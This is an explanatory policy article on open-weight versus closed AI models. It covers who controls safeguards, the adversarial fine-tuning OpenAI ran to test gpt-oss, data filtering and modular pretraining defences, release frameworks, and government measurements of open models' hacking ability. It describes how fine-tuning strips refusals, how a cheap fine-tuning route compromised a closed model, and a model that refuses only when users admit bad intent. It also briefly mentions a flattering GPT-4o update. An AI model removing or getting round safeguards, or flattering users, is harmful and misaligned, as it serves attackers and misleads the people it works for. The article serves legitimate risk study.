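# Open-weight and closed AI models: who controls behaviour, who can misuse it and who answers for it

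## What open and closed access let each party change

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT uses a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. If anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the model is an *open-weight model*. In a *closed model*, the weights stay with the organisation that trained it, and everyone else can use the model only through an app or a programming interface, which lets other programs send it requests. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed, though OpenAI also published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

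The difference matters more because open-weight models are capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. The report surveys the scientific evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from over 100 independent experts, and makes no policy recommendations.

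Three parties can affect how a model behaves. The *developer* trains it. A *host* runs it on servers for other people. A *modifier* alters the weights after the developer releases them. One company commonly fills all three roles for a closed model, while the developer, host and modifier of an open-weight model may never have been in contact.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

A model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from a list of written rules. The developer feeds an enormous number of examples to a network of simple connected units, and when the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad knowledge but no settled way of answering. The developer establishes one in post-training.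 Much of this stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and the developer also rewards outputs that human raters prefer. Post-training is also when the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Storing and running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The resulting file holds about 117 billion weights in roughly 61 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Fine-tuning also takes little computing by comparison, because it adjusts existing weights.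 A model's refusals come from fine-tuning, so anyone who has the file can redo the training that produced them without repeating the original training.

### One request by two routes

A hospital's system administrator might make an ordinary request to a model for a short program that checks whether the hospital's servers have a known security flaw. Someone planning to break into the hospital's network could send the same request, so developers use *safeguards*, which are measures against harmful use that are either trained into the model or placed around it.

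If the administrator uses a closed model, she usually needs an account, so the developer knows something about her and can ask for more information before unlocking sensitive functions. A filter, often a smaller model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, may check her request before it reaches the main model. The main model receives the request with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's text. The developer writes some of these instructions, and a business that builds a product on the model adds its own. A supplier of hospital software, for example, might use them to confine the model to technical support.

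Such instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company wants its models to resolve these conflicts. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of intended behaviour, and its core is a ranking that puts OpenAI's instructions first, the business customer's second and the user's third. Neither customers nor users are allowed to override a fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions. Most other behaviour is a default that people outside the company can change, including tone, length and even point of view. The administrator is not supposed to be able to get around a hard rule by rewording the request, though OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

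If the model produces the program, another filter may inspect it. The developer can then log the exchange, have staff and software search the logs for patterns that don't show in any single request, and close the account. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post about its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes three layers of defence against computer attacks: trained refusals, automatic classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of the attackers. Developers combine layers because each one misses some attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a high rate.

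The administrator could instead download gpt-oss-120b and run it on a computer in the hospital. This model is also trained to rank system instructions above the application developer's, and the developer's above the user's, but she would write all three. She would have no account with a provider, no filter would screen her requests unless she installed one, and any logs would be stored on her own disk. The hospital may choose this setup purely for privacy, since no information about its patients or security holes leaves the building.

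When someone runs OpenAI's open-weight model on their own hardware, the only OpenAI safeguards left are those trained into the model. The company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data and trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals, as OpenAI warned in the model card. The card added that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access, and that some businesses would need to replicate the protections around its hosted models themselves.

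Fine-tuning has many ordinary uses, and Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. But people also openly share models without safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, put the number of models on Hugging Face, a public library of models, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards at about 7,000. The figure comes from a search by label, so it counts uploads and doesn't measure how many people use the models or for what.

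### Who holds which control

Many people use open-weight models through an outside company that runs the weights on its own servers and sells access. To customers, the service can look just like a closed model, but the hosting company, rather than the model's developer, controls it.

| Means of control | Developer hosts its own closed model | Outside company hosts open weights | User runs the weights alone |
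|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer until release; the host can then fine-tune on data of its own | Developer until release; the user can then fine-tune on data of their own |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer sets them; the host can strengthen or remove them | Developer sets them; the user can remove them |
| System prompt | Developer, with customers' instructions ranked below | Host, and any customers it allows to write one | User |
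| Filters on input and output | Developer | Host, if it installs any | User, if they install any |
| Account checks | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Logs | Developer | Host | User |
| Updates | Developer, for all users at once | Developer can offer a new version; the host decides whether to adopt it | Developer can offer a new version; the user decides whether to adopt it |
| Withdrawal | Developer, for all users | Host, for its own service only | User, for their own copy only |

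*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper on testing open models, sorts safeguards by how much control the provider needs over the environment the model runs in. It treats access restrictions and controls on inputs and outputs as unworkable for open weights, because a malicious user can access the weights directly. That is true of the right-hand column, but an outside host can run account checks and filters on its own service as well as any developer can. However, a customer it turns away can download the same weights.

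A party may not use every power listed in the table. A host, for example, may keep logs that nobody reads. It is hard for outsiders to tell even whether a developer has used the controls that can be built into the model file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests in which the developer tampered with its own model, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have taken measures that their reports don't mention.

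### Why publication is final

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find another copy or may already have one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot roll back the copies people have already downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

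A closed model's traffic generally passes through one company's interface, where the company can check who its customers are and enforce its terms of use. No one can centrally monitor copies of an open-weight model running on private machines. Researchers therefore struggle to find out how far such a model has spread and what people do with it, so its harms and benefits are hard to estimate. A partial remedy is to put an identifying mark in the weights so that an investigator can later recognise the model, but common modifications can make existing marks undetectable.

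The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version at any time but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone who benefits from the flaw has an especially strong reason to keep the old version, and products that other companies have built on it keep the flaw until those companies update them.

After release, the developer can rely only on protections already built into the weights, and these have a poor record. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best tamper-resistant training has withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other teams tested it. An attacker might overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps in minutes, for some tens of dollars. The researchers conclude that such techniques can at best make tampering onerous.

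Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively. Casper and colleagues find this filtering promising for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One test of a data filter on gpt-oss found it ineffective. A model that has never learned a dangerous subject can still use information that a user supplies. It is unclear how much filtering can help with computer security, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

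### Between a chat window and a download

Developers can offer levels of access between a chat window and the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a seven-step scale, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are published without restrictions.

Fine-tuning through the developer's interface is an intermediate form of access. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer gets a private variant without seeing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used this route to compromise the safety training of a closed OpenAI model for less than a dollar. It argues that limits on downloads therefore address only part of the fine-tuning problem, and not its core. The argument holds for trained refusals but is weaker for later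 controls, because the developer can still monitor the variant in use and delete it. The developer may not notice a problem in time, however, since customers can disguise harmful training examples, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of such examples among the unsolved problems.

A developer can also keep a model closed and give different users access to different abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in a programme for trusted users, got the model's full computer security abilities. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Such a scheme depends mostly on the account check, and the developer decides who counts as a defender.

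A developer can also stage the release, offering the model to growing groups of users and publishing the weights last, after seeing what people do with it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could even allow fairly free fine-tuning in the meantime, to observe realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. In a more technical variant, users run some of the model's layers themselves and the developer keeps the others on a server. The constant traffic between the two slows the model down, and researchers have only a limited understanding of how hard it is to reconstruct the missing layers. None of the ten technical reports mentioned a staged release. When the stages end and the developer publishes the weights, it loses the powers it held as host.

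Closed weights may also leak or be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of theft as of December 2025, but doubted that data-centre security could withstand the best-equipped attackers. A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Open weights also differ from *open source*, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Open-source software usually comes with a licence that sets few conditions, and an open-source model in the full sense includes its training code and data. Most developers who publish weights keep the code and data to themselves. Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts what users may do. The gpt-oss models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but their model card describes the training data only in outline,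 as trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. The research project BigScience offers the weights, data and code for its BLOOM model, with restrictions on use. The weights are enough to control a model's behaviour, because anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and strip its safeguards. Data and code matter more to someone who wants to find out why the model behaves as it does.

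### Four concerns and four questions

People who disagree about open and closed models often worry about different things. One worry is *misuse*, the use of a model for harm, such as fraud, fake sexual images or cyberattacks. How much a release contributes to misuse depends on its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developer and user did not intend. This can happen without an ill-intentioned user. For example, OpenAI says that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a situation that the training did not cover.

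*Concentration of control* is the power of a few companies or governments to decide how widely used models behave and who may use them. Casper and colleagues write mostly about the risks of open weights, but they allow that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. OpenAI writes that it does not want a few people to control AI, and that it has often revised the Model Spec after public criticism. Its staff still approve the final text, including the hard rules.

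*Unclear responsibility* arises when several parties contribute to a harm and none of them is clearly accountable for it. Many people in several countries may handle an open-weight model before it causes harm, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable when someone has modified one for harmful ends. Legislators have begun to define when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

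A measure that reduces one of these dangers can worsen another. For example, an identity check that keeps out a fraudster also gives the company behind it some control over who may use the model. It therefore helps to ask, for any incident, who could change the model's behaviour, who could see what people used it for, who could stop it, and who answered for the result.

The questions of who could change something, see it or stop it are about powers, whether or not anyone used them. One party may have some of these powers without the others. Hugging Face can delete a file without knowing who runs it, and a user who sees a model misbehave on a company's server cannot change the weights. The question of who answered is about what happened afterwards, which may be a court judgment, a regulator's fine, a company's apology or no response from anyone.

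## OpenAI's gpt-oss: deciding on a release that cannot be undone

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It had postponed the release a month earlier to do more safety testing. Until it posted the files, only OpenAI could change the models or cancel the release. Posting them would permanently end that control, so OpenAI had to investigate any dangers beforehand.

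Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested for harm by counting how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is fundamentally flawed because it tests only the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify the model. The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, therefore carried out such an attack themselves, training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They kept the resulting versions in-house and measured those versions' capabilities.

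### The attack on gpt-oss

A test like this depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled team with good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They also assumed that the team could not build a model of gpt-oss's class from nothing. (One that could would hardly need the download.)

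The tests covered two of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe harm. The researchers left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

Through further training, the researchers easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its general abilities. They then made one version for biology and one for hacking, and judged each against two standards.

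OpenAI had a fixed standard for rating a model's ability in biology as "High": the model must give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

For the other standard, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version by getting around its refusals.

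| Biology test | Expert mark | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
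| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The modified model knew a lot and could write it down, but it was worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. Even its one-point lead over o3 is uncertain, because o3 scored higher on the same questions when OpenAI tested the final version of gpt-oss for the model card.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. None of the open-weight rivals had received the same hostile training, which would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison if anything overstates gpt-oss's relative risk.

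The hacking version improved much less. It scored three points below o3 on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an entire attack, and every model scored zero without help.

Most of the failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The unmodified gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. More attempts would have helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve three quarters of the professional set with 367 attempts at each challenge. An attacker searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably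 could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers judged the added risk to be small, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

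OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, and a real attacker could try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Some scores also had margins of error several points wide.

### Small steps and a rising total

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of judging a release by its marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They apply it to intentional misuse, and compare open models with both closed models and older technologies such as web search. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, publishing it adds little risk.

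They proposed the measure because the argument about open models had become muddled. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured any added risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a paper from a meeting at Columbia University, summarises their six-step method. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, gives evidence of what the release adds, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The gpt-oss study is strong on the threat and on the comparison with other models, but it has much less on defences and treats test scores as the only thing that determines how much risk a model adds.

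Each release in a series can pass such a test while the total danger rises. Suppose 4% of untrained people who attempt some dangerous laboratory task would succeed with the best open-weight model available. Developers agree that a release is acceptable if it raises this figure by no more than two percentage points. The first developer publishes a model that raises it to 6%, which passes. That model is now the best available, so the second developer measures from 6% and can publish a model that raises the figure to 8%.

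| Point in the series | Success rate | Rise over the previous best model | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 4% | | |
| After the 1st release | 6% | 2 points | 2 points |
| After the 5th release | 14% | 2 points | 10 points |
| After the 10th release | 24% | 2 points | 20 points |

If a thousand people attempt the task each year, the expected number of successes rises from 40 to 240, even though no developer has broken the rule. A fixed ceiling of 15% would have stopped the sixth release, which raises the success rate to 16%. Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because with a margin of error of three points, every developer in the series can truthfully report no measurable change.

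Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond even if no single release made a clear jump, so they write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They thought even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at the pace of the time.

The choice of baseline also matters because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model. A closed model such as o3 can count as something attackers already have, since people do trick closed models into helping them. But an open-weight model that passed because it was no worse than o3 would still be in circulation after o3 had been withdrawn.

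### A moving baseline and no outside veto

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation, object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework, against a standard that keeps changing and without external oversight. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Outsiders could rely only on whatever safety assurances those companies gave. Meanwhile, people had published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards.

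According to the model card, OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. With those two in the comparison, gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open-weight models could do in the biology tests. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had tested it a few weeks earlier.

Outside reviewers examined the method, though the release did not depend on their consent. OpenAI gave an early draft and some unpublished details to SecureBio, to METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and to the researcher Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session with them. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data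 for the simulated attack, but declined to rerun all the tests with a stronger software set-up because it expected little gain.

The test has a reasonable defence. Its baseline moves because the available models change, and once an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, holding back another one protects few people. This is the core of the marginal-risk argument, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the answer to change as models and society's defences changed. OpenAI also didn't rely on the comparison alone. A model that reached High would have failed the fixed standard however good its rivals were, whereas the invented series had no such limit.

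That reply deals with the moving baseline fairly well, as long as the ceiling stays in place, but it does much less to address the complaint about oversight. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and appointed the committee that reviewed the results, and nobody outside the company could block the release. OpenAI did answer for its decision by publishing its reasons, which is more than Özcan and colleagues found at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

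### Knowledge the model never had

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try to make them less dangerous. Because fine-tuning easily removes refusals, much recent work concerns what the model learns in the first place.

OpenAI had tried a mild form of this. Besides filtering out some hazardous material, it cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, so the remaining data was apparently enough for it to learn the subject.

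In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using all the training text for some and first removing documents related to biological threats for others.

The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words and let more than nine in ten documents through. A small language model then classified the rest as keep or discard. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

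The researchers measured the effect with harmless biology questions that test knowledge which tends to accompany dangerous expertise. The standard set of such questions is easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop.

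The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The models remained resistant, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which a business might do innocently, did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid another defence that the researchers had added after training.

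This is the best result of its kind so far, but the attack was much smaller than the one OpenAI considered. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, while the attacker in the gpt-oss study has a budget in the millions. The models also had only about a seventeenth as many weights as gpt-oss-120b.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well when the passage was in the prompt. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage could also read it, so the model may add little when the information is easy to find. I am less reassured about hard technical material, which a reader might want help understanding. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the passages. But no combination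 of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage.

The team also trained models on fake documents containing false biology, which often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Parts that come out before publication

Filtering training data takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including people who develop vaccines. A developer could train one model with virology data for them and another without it for the public, but each extra version would require another full training run.

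*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce all the versions in one training run. The researchers, mostly from the company AE Studio, with two from Anthropic, add several small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for specialised code. When the network trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared core does so only some of the time. Most of the knowledge of virology therefore ends up in the virology module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

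With four modules, one training run could replace five separately filtered models at a fifth of the training cost. The team tested models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At each size, a model with a module removed did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered text, and larger models lost the subject more completely.

Developers may find another result more useful, because nobody can label all of a huge training set correctly. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, then scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well, so 0 would mean complete removal and 1 no removal. Filtering scored 0.85, because the unlabelled virology texts stayed in the training data as general text. The modular model scored 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise,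 it absorbs knowledge from similar texts even if they are unlabelled.

A score of 0.60 is still far from 0, though some of it reflects general skill with language, which helps a model predict any text. The attempts to restore the missing subjects also used only about half a million tokens each, roughly a six-hundredth of what the Deep Ignorance models withstood. Nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a leading model, or that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some subjects may overlap too much to separate.

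Roland and colleagues discuss open-weight release in only one sentence, suggesting that a developer might delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. If that worked, the public could download a safer model. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and would alone decide who could use the virology knowledge left out of the public version.

### What the 2026 frameworks ask for

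The most detailed guidance on such decisions is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models that faces these decisions itself. Before any release near the frontier, the framework would require hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out. Testers should have full access to the weights and also try the other common ways of altering a model. The developer should test again when the training data, the method or the model's tools change in an important way.

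They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because anyone can download it and the developer can't turn some people away, as it could with a closed model. Few people could modify a very large model themselves, but one professional team can remove its safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model may be released in full, provided the risk would stay acceptable even if someone modified it maliciously. A yellow model calls for a restricted or gradual release. Z.ai chose this approach for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, letting selected security partners test the model before it published the weights. A red model stays unpublished until it passes a new evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after release, the only remaining options are measures elsewhere in society.

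To address the problem of small steps, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated progress of open models should change the threshold for release, but they set no figure or interval. Another of their rules works against this by basing the depth of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model well below them needs only light checks, so as closed models improve, an open model of the same ability could move into the lighter category without becoming any less dangerous.

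Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes the narrower demand that developers write down which attacker they assume before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the data. The description should cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI's study already states several of these. If rival developers did the same, readers could tell whether two models had both passed a hard test or one company had assumed a weaker attacker.

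Neither document is binding. Assigning a model to a zone requires an overall judgement about the model, its likely misusers and how much harm a society can absorb, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also don't settle who should be responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

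## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: advanced hacking ability in downloadable models

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the model could not complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Over the following year, downloadable models became much better at hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and those of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

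The danger these releases added depends on what closed models could already do and how well defenders had used the time since those models appeared.

### Anthropic's head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a closed model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, reports that Anthropic instead offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company called it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. (An *exploit* is a program or input that turns a flaw in software into a way of attacking it.)

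*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same hacking ability. It wanted trusted defenders to find software flaws first, and they found more than 10,000 in critical software. Because Anthropic kept control of the weights, it could still cut off a partner or withdraw the model.

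After someone finds a flaw in software, its maintainers have to repair it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the repair. Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase in the months after the announcement. A hospital outside the programme could not search its own systems for flaws with Mythos Preview, so it benefited only if it used software that a partner had checked and installed the updates.

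The time available for all this depends on the *capability lag*, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones on a given kind of task. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can have the same ability without needing an account that a provider could close.

### How the UK institute measured the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. In the summer of 2026 it published its first analysis of the lag between open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper matches an open-weight model with the closed model that got about the same score, then counts the months between their release dates.

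AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience, eight normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest were in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

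For the second test, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

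AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 figure comes from only two open-weight models, so it is better evidence that the lag had become short than that it will keep shrinking.

AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall because it lacks a hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan, and the step count doesn't show which. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

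GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would appear between early August and early November.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

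| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the simulated network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full-length run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

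These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. Low prices matter most to an attacker who can fail repeatedly and keep trying. One run of Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far into the network.

### A second measurement, and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and combined the results of several hacking tests into one score. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points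 means ten times the odds of solving a task:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(s_A - s_B)/400}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores. If model A solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points lower would solve it about once in eleven attempts.

GLM-5.2 was still well behind the strongest closed models. It solved 39% of a collection of hard "capture the flag" challenges, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the filters around the closed models for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models could do without them. A member of the public using GPT-5.5 would have met more obstacles.

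A month after GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the two governments' institutes tested it together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if given initial access and told to do so. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because they could run only a few of their tests on the model.

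### What GLM-5.2 refused

The lag measures a model's ability but not its willingness to help. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing its hacking ability.

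CAISI's results are more mixed. It wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But the model refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an exploit step by step with software tools. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to bad intentions, which an attacker has no reason to do.

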